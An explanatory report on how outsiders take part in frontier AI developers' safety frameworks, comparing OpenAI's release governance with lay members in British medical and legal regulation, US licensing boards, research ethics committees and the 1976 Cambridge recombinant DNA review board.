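# Outside participation in AI developers' safety governance and codes of conduct

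## Who writes AI safety frameworks and where outsiders can enter

Companies that build advanced AI systems largely write their own safety rules and mostly judge whether they have followed them. Outside participation means giving part of that work to people who neither work for the company nor invest in it, such as independent testers, ethicists, lawyers, campaigning organisations and members of the public. Doctors, lawyers and medical researchers also regulate themselves, but over the years they have admitted lay people to their regulatory bodies. AI companies began considering outside participation later, and so far each has handled it differently.

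The main document is the safety framework, in which a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) states which severe risks it tests for, what safeguards it will apply and who decides. A code of conduct is broader and covers the behaviour of a company, a profession or, at AI companies, the models themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls the code for its models the Model Spec.

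### What a framework contains

METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one. OpenAI still credits METR with the idea in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

Most of these frameworks are based on an if-then rule. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises certain safeguards if the model has it. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine recurring parts. Thresholds are one, and the others are security measures for the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run), safeguards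 on use, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for those tests, accountability, and a procedure for updating the document. All twelve frameworks address accountability, but only eight give conditions for halting development.

Many of these documents fulfil a promise in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies voluntarily agreed in May 2024 to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and four more joined later. The eighth and last paragraph of the commitments is the most relevant to outsiders. In it, each company promises to explain "how, if at all" it involves outsiders, such as academics, governments, civil society and the public, in judging how risky its models are, whether its framework is good enough,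 and whether it keeps to that framework.

The words "if at all" mean that companies must disclose outside participation but need not allow any. A company that involves nobody can keep this promise by saying so publicly. Other paragraphs go slightly further. Companies should define their risk thresholds with input from "trusted actors", which the text doesn't define beyond naming home governments, and should consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate". They also promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* singled out that exception as a limit on the whole promise.

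### One release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff first run automated tests on any new model that could plausibly cross a capability threshold. They send the results, in a Capabilities Report, to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", which is slower work such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions.

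The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above both and can review decisions and demand information, and the board itself can reverse a decision. In a November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described the same bodies more loosely, saying they "may" review and oversee its determinations.

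On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest level, in a forthcoming model named Astra. At that level, its 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and let other work continue, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Whether this partial pause met the framework's requirement depends on whether adequate safeguards existed by then, which OpenAI judged for itself. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

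The internal chain does sometimes stop or limit a release. OpenAI has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's own safety standards. In November 2026 it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. But company insiders set the standards, ran the tests and gave permission, and only the board could overrule them.

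### Where an outsider could come in

An outsider could enter this process at five points: when the company drafts its rules, when it assesses a model, when it decides whether to release the model, when someone checks compliance, and when the company amends the rules.

When OpenAI chooses which risks to track, it takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. Sometimes it asks more widely. In September 2026 it published guidelines for safer training and invited comments from "the community", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such an invitation does not oblige a company to answer the comments or change anything.

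Outsiders have the most room to participate in assessment. If OpenAI judges that a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and it may have them test its safeguards by attacking them. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts, who need not know much about AI, for an opinion on the evidence it is reviewing. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test Astra's capabilities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this would happen before deployment. In each case, OpenAI decides whether to involve outsiders and which ones to choose.

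Outsiders in the ordinary sense take no part in the release decision. The closest they come is the board committee. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, its members were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. They had made their careers outside OpenAI, but they serve as its directors and represent no outside body. Anthropic, a rival developer, has tried a different approach with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors.

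To ensure compliance with its 2025 framework, OpenAI relies on its own employees, who can report suspected violations for the company to investigate. The framework's firmest requirement for outside involvement is that third-party auditors regularly validate the computer security controls for models at the High level. No comparable audit checks whether OpenAI followed the rest of the framework. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within a developer for a period with access to its systems and staff, could fill that gap. California can also fill part of it, because the state now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

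Amendment is the most closed of the five. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists who may propose changes, all of whom work for the company: the Safety Advisory Group, two heads of safety teams, the chief information security and compliance officers, the general counsel and the executive leadership. Material changes go to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI publishes a list of changes, with reasons, within 30 days after the update. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intends to "involve external organizations" as its approach develops, but it did not name any or describe their role.

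### Kinds of outsider and degrees of power

The term "outsider" covers four different groups. Technical evaluators, such as METR's staff, test models and safeguards. Professional advisers bring knowledge from another field, such as ethics, law, or the biology needed to judge what someone trying to poison people would find difficult. Civil society organisations represent a cause or a section of the public. Lay people are included because they have no relevant credentials. OpenAI's two frameworks provide mainly for evaluators and expert advisers. Neither names civil society organisations as participants, though the newer one refers to "other stakeholders", and lay people appear in it mainly as users who might report an incident.

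These outsiders also differ in what they may do. The weakest role is consultation, in which a company asks for their views and need not reply. An adviser has a recognised part in a particular decision, but the company can ignore the advice. An inspector has direct access to unreleased models, internal records or staff. Some outsiders may publish their findings, but how freely depends on who has editorial control and who can redact specified information first. OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Finally, outsiders with binding power can make decisions that the company has committed to carry out.

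Having one of these powers does not mean having the others. An evaluator may see a great deal but have no right to publish any of it, while a campaigning group can publish whatever it likes about a company without having any inside access. Even a seat on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would confer only advisory power, since the group itself can only advise.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments ("we will") earned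 more than tentative ones ("we may consider").

| Developer | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. The governance gap is the widest of the four groups, which suggests that most companies could tighten their oversight now, without waiting for better science. The governance score combines internal and external checks, so it doesn't directly measure outside participation. But the internal checks were thin too, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored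 zero on internal audit. METR found that all twelve frameworks address accountability, so the low scores suggest that companies seldom specify the oversight they mention.

The grades have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They graded documents, which can differ from what companies do. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the published evaluation results that its framework promised. A company could also earn marks for promising outside audits and then pick weak or dependent auditors. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. Rankings also depend on the method. AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while this study scored them almost equally.

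The study also predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. OpenAI begins its section on outside experts by stating that it "may solicit and obtain" their input, which is no firmer than the conditional promises of 2025. Loose wording now matters legally too, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a company is unlikely to violate its framework by not doing something it only said it "may" do.

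### The arguments, and five questions to ask

Those who favour outside participation make four main claims. The first is that people whose pay and prospects do not depend on a release will judge it more soundly. The second is that outsiders know things the company's staff do not, and OpenAI says that independent organisations bring "additional perspectives and methodological approaches". The third is that legitimacy requires giving those who bear a risk a say in it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* describes an open letter in which more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions raised this complaint about the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The fourth is that outsiders can give early warning because they notice trouble that insiders have stopped seeing or would rather not report.

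There are five arguments against outside participation. First, outsiders may leak plans and methods that competitors want. Second, each additional person with access to a dangerous model is another way for the model, or knowledge of how to misuse it, to get out. Third, review takes time that a company may not have, either because a rival is close behind or because a flaw needs fixing immediately. Fourth, few outsiders understand the systems well enough to improve a decision. Fifth, outsiders who depend on a company for access, income or standing come to share its views (capture), and their presence then gives the company undeserved credibility.

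All nine are claims about how people behave in particular arrangements, so experience can test them. Five questions make very different arrangements comparable:

1. Who enters, and who chooses them? A company that picks its own critics can pick mild ones.
2. What do they see? An opinion on a summary is worth less than one on the underlying evidence.
3. What can they decide or publish?
4. Who pays them, and who can dismiss them?
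5. What changed because they were there? This is the hardest to answer, since a company may have been about to make the same change anyway.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may consult an independent expert. OpenAI chooses the expert and selects the evidence. The expert gives an opinion but decides nothing, and the framework provides no right to publish that opinion. It does not cover fees or dismissal. The group considers the opinion alongside other material, and OpenAI records the group's reasoning internally. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, while the public learns what OpenAI chooses to disclose about its reasons for the release.

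## Lay members in the regulation of doctors and lawyers

Until the 2000s, British doctors and lawyers governed themselves much as AI companies do now. After a series of scandals and complaints, the government gave some of this work to lay members, who come from outside the profession. Lay members now hold half the seats on the council that governs doctors and a majority on the board that oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales.

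### The General Medical Council

The General Medical Council (GMC) decides who may practise medicine in the UK and sets the standards for those who do. When Parliament created it in 1858, it had 24 members, all but six of them from the royal colleges and universities, according to the GMC's *Our history*. The king appointed its first member from outside medicine, the politician Edward Hilton Young.

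For a long time, reforms of the General Medical Council gave ordinary doctors more power. In the 1970s the Merrison Committee, a government inquiry, recommended that doctors elect a majority of the Council's members. Parliament required this in the *Medical Act 1978* and again in the *Medical Act 1983*. The Privy Council, a body of formal advisers to the Crown made up mostly of senior politicians, raised the number of elected seats from 50 to 54 in the *General Medical Council (Constitution) Amendment Order 1989*. By the late 1990s about a quarter of the Council's members were lay.

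Two cases then discredited the arrangement. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, two surgeons kept operating on children's hearts despite evidence that too many were dying, and more than 30 children died who could have lived. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered hundreds of his patients, and the GMC struck him off only after a court had sentenced him to life in prison. Each case led to a public inquiry. The Shipman Inquiry concluded that the GMC put fairness to doctors above the protection of patients wherever its procedures left room for discretion (Allensworth and Gallagher, *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, 2024). The inquiry recommended explicit standards for each stage of a case and a separate body to decide the outcome.

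The GMC had begun to change before that report appeared. In July 2003 it shrank from 104 members to 35, of whom 40% were lay. Elections continued after that, although the GMC's own history mentions their end in the same passage as the reduction. The Privy Council's *General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2002* provided for 19 elected members, 2 appointed and 14 nominated, so doctors still elected a majority of the body that disciplined them.

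In its 2007 white paper, *Trust, assurance and safety*, the government proposed replacing this majority with equal numbers of lay and professional members (Choudhari, 2008, *The White Paper and regulatory reforms*). It also accepted an argument from Dame Janet Smith, who had chaired the Shipman Inquiry, that elected members tend to see themselves as representing the doctors who voted for them. The Department of Health's *Implementing the White Paper Trust, Assurance and Safety* (2008) set out the details, which were developed by a working group under Niall Dickson, chief executive of the King's Fund health charity.

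| From | Doctors | Lay members | How members gained their seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | 24 | None | 18 from royal colleges and universities |
| 1978 Act | A majority, mostly elected | About a quarter by the late 1990s | Election, appointment or nomination |
| July 2003 | 21 | 14 | Doctors elected 19 of the 35 |
| January 2009 | 12 | 12 | The Privy Council appointed all 24 |
| January 2013 | 6 | 6 | The Privy Council appoints all 12, including the chair |

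The profession objected strongly. James Johnson, who led the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, complained that the white paper swept aside the whole principle of professionally led regulation (Johnson (2007), in *Will we be getting good doctors and safer patients?*). The BMA also warned that doctors might hesitate to speak up for patients against the government if the state, which already employed most of them through the National Health Service, also chose their regulator (Management in Practice (2007), in *BMA warns new regulations may “muzzle” doctors guarding patients’ interests*). The same problem could arise in any scheme where a government picks the outsiders, since they may be independent of the industry but still depend on the minister who chose them.

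### Recruitment and disciplinary panels

Open competition is meant to reduce that dependence. Candidates for the Council apply against published criteria. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, guides the selection, and the Privy Council then appoints the members. The *Medical Act 1983*, as amended, requires a Privy Council order to set the numbers of doctors and lay members and their terms of office. The Privy Council can remove a member on grounds listed in the order, such as certain criminal convictions. The GMC pays Council members, but neither it nor the doctors it regulates can dismiss one for an unwelcome opinion.

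The GMC no longer decides serious disciplinary cases. It investigates complaints, and two of its case examiners, one a doctor and one a lay person, must agree on the next step. They can close the case, warn the doctor, agree changes to the doctor's practice, or refer the case to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service. The GMC funds this service, which reports to the GMC's Council twice a year but is accountable to Parliament.

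The service draws three people for each hearing from a pool of around 300. Usually they are a legally qualified chair, a doctor and a lay member, so the doctor is in the minority. Sometimes the chair is a second doctor instead. In the six months before the UK's first pandemic lockdown, non-doctors had the majority in 108 of 152 new cases, or 71%.

The lay member decides each case jointly with the other two members, rather than only offering a patient's perspective. The three first establish what happened, on the balance of probabilities, then judge whether the doctor is fit to practise now, and finally choose a sanction, which can be a warning, conditions on the doctor's work, suspension or erasure from the register. Public guidance limits their discretion by listing aggravating and mitigating factors and suggesting sanctions for particular kinds of misconduct. A doctor can appeal to the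 High Court against a harsh decision, and the Professional Standards Authority can appeal against a lenient one.

Tribunal members are part-time, self-employed contractors. The service selects them for analytical ability, judgement and integrity, and pays them for the time they work. New members receive several days of training, then one training day a year. GMC members and officers may not serve, nor may anyone whom a tribunal has suspended or struck off.

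In rules for its disciplinary committees, the General Medical Council (2003) defined a lay person as someone who is not a doctor and holds no other qualification registrable under the Medical Act, so a nurse, a hospital manager or a solicitor would qualify. This definition and the selection criteria together favour people with experience of committees and evidence over a random sample of patients.

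### Separating lawyers' interests from their regulation

The regulation of lawyers in England and Wales changed after criticism that their professional bodies had conflicting roles. The Law Society both represented and regulated solicitors, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers, so the bodies that lobbied for lawyers also handled complaints against them. In 2003 the government asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the system.

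Clementi considered moving all regulation to a new public authority. In December 2004 he instead recommended leaving it with the professional bodies, provided that each separated its regulatory work from its representative work and that a new board supervised them all. Parliament put this scheme into the Legal Services Act 2007. The Law Society had already placed its regulatory staff in a separate arm, which took the name Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) nine months before the Act passed.

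The supervising body is the Legal Services Board. The Lord Chancellor, the justice minister, appoints its chair and ordinary members. The chair and a majority of the members must be lay, which under the Act means they have never been authorised to practise law. The professions pay for the Board through a levy. The Board can refuse changes to a regulator's rules, give the regulator binding directions and fine it. It also requires the regulators, including the SRA, to have lay majorities on their own boards.

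The collapse of the law firm Axiom Ince tested both layers of this system. The firm had grown quickly by buying other firms, and its owner also held several of its compliance posts. When it stopped trading in October 2023, about £60 million of clients' money was missing and some 1,400 people lost their jobs, according to the Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince*.

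The Board then commissioned a review of the SRA from Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish law firm that the SRA does not regulate. The firm's report of October 2024 found that the SRA had not acted "adequately, effectively or efficiently" and had not taken all the steps it could or should have, according to Legal Futures' *SRA “should have done more” to prevent Axiom Ince, says LSB report*. In May 2025 the Board issued binding directions requiring the SRA to improve how it identifies risks to consumers. The directions also covered its supervision of firms that buy or merge with others and its procedures before it closes a firm down. The Lord Chancellor told the SRA "to take accountability", which Legal Futures read as a possible reference to the SRA's earlier refusal to apologise.

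The SRA was once part of the Law Society, but the two have split so far that the Law Society (2025) welcomed the action against the SRA. The Berkeley Partnership's *LSB Directions Independent Assurance Review Report* assessed the SRA's compliance with the directions and also reviewed a further serious event, at the firm PM Law.

These outsiders could choose their own investigator, publish the criticism and order changes, which an AI company's advisers usually cannot do. But they used these powers after the money had gone, and the directions came 19 months after the collapse. The SRA's lay-majority board had not prevented the failure either. A lay majority may make a regulator less protective of the profession, but it does not ensure that staff notice a firm in trouble or act quickly when they do.

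### Whether lay members change decisions

Allensworth and Gallagher make the most direct comparison of disciplinary outcomes. They coded 264 cases from five years of decisions by the Tennessee medical board, where doctors judge doctors, and 218 UK tribunal cases from 2019 and 2020. They counted a penalty as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily. In the UK 88% of cases ended in a severe penalty, compared with 56% in Tennessee. For sexual misconduct the figures were 95% and 67%, and for fraud 89% and 63%.

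The cases of two doctors illustrate the difference. Michael Lapaglia, a Tennessee doctor who sold prescriptions, kept his licence after a first disciplinary case in 2014, and in 2019 a panel found him fit to practise because he "has a good heart". He later served a federal prison sentence. In Britain, Katie McAllister supplied an opioid and a sedative to a friend, who died of a suspected overdose. A jury acquitted her of homicide, but she was guilty of drug offences. A tribunal suspended her in 2017, and a second tribunal struck her off in 2020 after evidence emerged that she had lied.

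It is unclear how much of this is due to lay members. Three of the six panels McAllister faced had a majority of doctors. The British reforms also introduced paid and trained members, detailed guidance on penalties, and public hearings, and they separated the people who write the rules from those who apply them. Any of these changes could have made decisions tougher. All the British cases date from after the reforms, so they cannot be used to measure the reforms' effect.

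The two sets of cases also differ in how they reached a decision. According to a footnote in the article, the GMC privately settled 632 of the 842 cases that passed its first screening in 2023, although the main text gives the private share as under a third. If the footnote is right, tribunals hear mainly the most serious quarter of cases, which would be likely to bring severe penalties anyway. Tennessee also imposed severe penalties on a larger share of its doctors in 2018, about one in 535 compared with one in 1,300 in the UK. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that Tennessee probably has more misconduct to punish, partly because of the opioid crisis. The UK was still stricter relative to the number of complaints, with severe penalties equal to 2.3% of the total, compared with 1.3% in Tennessee.

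Comparisons within the United States avoid some of these problems, because many states have added "public members", the American term for lay members, to similar licensing boards. Few boards have enough of them to outvote the profession. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) identified 1,790 boards and recorded who the law requires to sit on them. Roughly 85% must have a majority of active licence holders, according to the Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*. Rhode Island has the only medical board without a majority of medical professionals.

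An early study, Graddy and Nichol's *Public Members on Occupational Licensing Boards* (1989), examined how public members affected legislatures' licensing reforms rather than how boards treated individual practitioners. In later data on medical licensing in the fifty states, from 1986 to 1993, boards with public members tended to have entry requirements with an educational justification. Requirements were harder to justify on educational grounds where boards were more independent of the state or where medical associations gave more to political campaigns.

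More recent figures show a similar pattern. The Center for the Study of Economic Liberty's *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) measured how much the beauty industry controlled its licensing boards. In the eight states with the strongest industry control, qualifying took 50 calendar days longer than the national average. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigns for looser licensing, found that required training averaged about 340 days where licence holders and training schools had the least control of the boards, and 435 days where people with a financial interest controlled them completely.

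These differences between states do not establish that public members caused them. A state that distrusts licensing may both appoint more public members and demand less training. Few states change a board's make-up while everything else stays the same, so researchers seldom get a clean before-and-after test. The evidence that public members affect discipline is weaker still. Allensworth and Gallagher report that staffing and funding were among the few factors correlated with how often medical boards disciplined doctors. Board composition might still matter indirectly, because licence fees fund most boards and the professionals who run them have a reason to keep fees low.

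Many public members also lack independence. Allensworth and Gallagher think that most owe their seats to political patronage, and cite research finding that public members come to identify with the profession over time. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing, reported in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (2022) that professional associations choose the pool of candidates in 96 instances across 23 states. The Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* found that the state's boards often operate without the public members that a 1975 law requires. *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), which compared legal and medical boards in three states, concluded that citizen members might improve public acceptance of the boards but could amount to a "cosmetic change".

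The professions defend their seats mainly on grounds of expertise. The Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing's *Role of the Boards* warns that if public members take existing seats, boards will lose specialists and overlook details that matter for safety. The British tribunals avoid most of that loss by keeping a doctor on every panel without guaranteeing doctors a majority. On the present evidence, adding lay seats alone often changes a board's membership but not its decisions. Lay members are most likely to change decisions when they are numerous, independently chosen and trained, and when the whole panel has published rules to follow.

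### Whether the comparison holds for AI developers

Lay members of medical tribunals have power because doctors need a licence to practise. A tribunal can end a doctor's career by removing them from the register, and a doctor who wants to return must wait at least five years. Of the 13 who applied in 2019, two succeeded. AI engineers don't need a licence, so an engineer dismissed by one company can start work at a competitor the next day.

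A doctor also has personal duties that do not depend on the employer. The GMC's *Good medical practice* applies in every hospital, so a doctor who refuses to do something dangerous can cite it. An engineer who objects to the release of a model usually has only the company's own framework to cite, and the company can amend it. The GMC's authority comes from Parliament, whereas a company that sets up a lay panel voluntarily can abolish it after a decision it dislikes. California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks narrows this gap, but it applies only to companies.

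Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, made a broader version of this objection in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argued that AI development lacks the features that make medical ethics work: a shared aim comparable to the patient's health, a long professional history, tested ways to put principles into practice, and legal accountability for individuals. Computing does have professional societies with codes of ethics, but people can build AI systems without joining one. The lack of tested methods may be the hardest to remedy, because a tribunal can't apply detailed standards until someone knows what those standards should be.

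Much of the British design could arguably work without licensing. The Law Society moved its regulatory staff into a separate arm before the 2007 Act passed, although it knew that legislation was coming. An AI company could make a similar split by contract or through its corporate charter. Its executives would still write the safety framework, but a separate panel would decide whether the company had followed it. Panel members could have protections that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks: open recruitment by an outside body, fixed terms and guaranteed pay.

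Allensworth and Gallagher give a further reason to separate writing rules from applying them. When the same people do both, they can write strict rules and then forgive each breach. If someone else decides the cases, the rule-makers have to say in advance what counts as a breach and what the consequences should be. For an AI developer, that would mean replacing phrases such as "when feasible" with conditions that an outsider could check.

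The panel would be better suited to judging past conduct than to making forecasts. British tribunals mostly judge past conduct, and a lay person can judge whether a doctor lied about missing drugs. A lay person could similarly judge whether a company ran the tests it had promised. Forecasting whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon requires specialists, and a lay member could mainly test whether the specialists' reasons support their conclusion. A private panel would also be unable to use a court to compel evidence from the company unless the contract provided for it.

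Others have proposed licensing for AI. Mittelstadt suggested licensing individual developers of high-risk systems as members of a profession. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for advanced models under an independent oversight body. The last two proposals would license companies or their models rather than individuals. Licensing companies seems more natural for frontier AI, because hundreds of people contribute to a model and executives decide whether to release it. The SRA's regulation of law firms as well as individual solicitors is a precedent.

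An AI licensing scheme could repeat the problems of the American boards if the companies it regulates run it. Allensworth describes how occupational licensing tends to raise prices and shut people out of work, with doubtful effects on quality. Only a few companies can currently build the most advanced models, and an AI licensing board would probably turn to them for expertise. If they also filled its seats, they could set entry requirements that new competitors cannot afford and be lenient with one another.

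## Lay members on research ethics and biosafety committees

American universities and hospitals run two kinds of committee that can stop their own staff's research and must include outsiders. An institutional review board (IRB) reviews proposed studies on human subjects and can approve them, require changes or refuse them. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant or synthetic DNA (DNA that scientists have spliced together or built in a laboratory). An AI company could copy these committees more easily than it could copy a medical tribunal, because they are part of the organisation whose work they review and do not depend on a licence to practise.

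### Membership rules

US federal regulations require an institutional review board (IRB) to have at least five members. They must include a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, as the US Office of Research Integrity's *Human Subjects Brief History* explains. Under this rule, one person could fill the last two places. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) distinguishes scientists from non-scientists by their training, background and occupation.

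A board can meet only if a majority of its members attend, including at least one non-scientist. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance* defines a majority as one more than half the members. Under that definition, a board of 20 could meet with 11 people, ten of them scientists. The non-scientist could be an employee of the institution, and the unaffiliated member need not attend. The scientists could outvote a lone non-scientist on every decision.

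The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, also requires biosafety committees to have at least five members, but at least two must come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, according to the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*. NIH's *Externally Administered IBC FAQs* (2011) clarifies that these outside members must be local to the laboratory even if a distant organisation runs the committee. UCCS's *Guide to NIH Guidelines* notes that the rules bind every institution that receives NIH money for the kind of research these committees review.

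Outsiders on a biosafety committee are there to represent the people who live near the laboratory. The IRB rule does not specify a group for its unaffiliated member to represent. An accreditation standard, AAHRPP's *Element II.1.A*, partly fills this gap by requiring at least one IRB member who represents the general perspective of research participants.

Institutions can usually choose their own outside members. Under UNT Health's *IBC Charter*, the vice-president for research appoints the whole biosafety committee, including its outside members, for three-year terms that can be renewed repeatedly. *IRB Composition* describes another university, where the provost appoints the review board after consulting faculty representatives and the unaffiliated member cannot have a relative at the university. Neither university fills these seats by open competition, as Britain's medical council does.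 In the 1970s, the outsider on a review board was often a minister or a lawyer, and most of the other members worked for the institution.

A single outsider among ten specialists may defer to them or be outvoted. How much an outsider can contribute also depends on whether someone without technical training can follow the argument. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel made up entirely of non-specialists to settle a technical dispute.

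### The dispute in Cambridge

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, usually the bacterium *E. coli*, which then copied it. Since *E. coli* lives in the human gut, some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some of their own experiments. NIH then set up a committee to write safety guidelines and published them in June 1976.

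The guidelines banned the most dangerous experiments and sorted laboratories into four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, the type used in biological warfare research. Berger (1978), in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, called this "a form of self-regulation". Scientists had written the rules for other scientists, the rules applied only to NIH's grantees, and the only penalty was losing the grant. Berger, an assistant attorney general of New York State, also doubted that an agency could easily police research it sponsored.

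Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long disliked Harvard, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were lay people who did not know the abbreviations. He warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Others asked whether the risk was zero, and the scientists' probabilistic answers were poorly received, according to Cambridge Day (2026).

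Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that after a second hearing, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

### How the board worked

Sullivan considered two other kinds of panel before choosing one made up of residents. His reasons appear in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists because, he argued, scientists were the ones who disagreed, and few who understood the subject would come to it without a settled view.

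Sullivan chose nine residents, whom Cramer listed with their occupations in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. They included a former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, and Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University. None of them did recombinant DNA research, but they were far from a random sample of the city, since most had experience of public service, committees or technical work.

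The city's health commissioner chaired the board at first, but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, and Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, took over as chairman.

The board's task was to advise on whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, not on whether genetic engineering was a good idea. It could request laboratory plans and reports from the biosafety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. Although the board could only advise, it had more access to information than many outside advisers to companies have.

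The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people over more than four months and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials and prominent supporters of the research to laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, a left-wing group critical of it. Board members listened to both sides much as a jury would, and all of them helped decide which issues remained unresolved.

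Krimsky described the board's reasoning in comments published with Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*. Members raised questions that did not require the ability to do the experiments. They noticed that scientists who called the research free of risk often argued from analogy or from little data. Some members doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what would happen in a working laboratory. Members also asked about slow dangers, such as an infection that caused illness years later, whereas the NIH guidelines concentrated on short-term risks.

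### Recommendations and the ordinance

The board decided unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. The council put its proposals into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none, with Vellucci voting in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added these conditions to the federal guidelines:

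- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its biosafety committee had to include technicians and at least one community member from outside the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board had to approve.
- P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria, classed as EK2, that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- Laboratories had to check that their bacteria were pure and test whether the altered organisms resisted common antibiotics.
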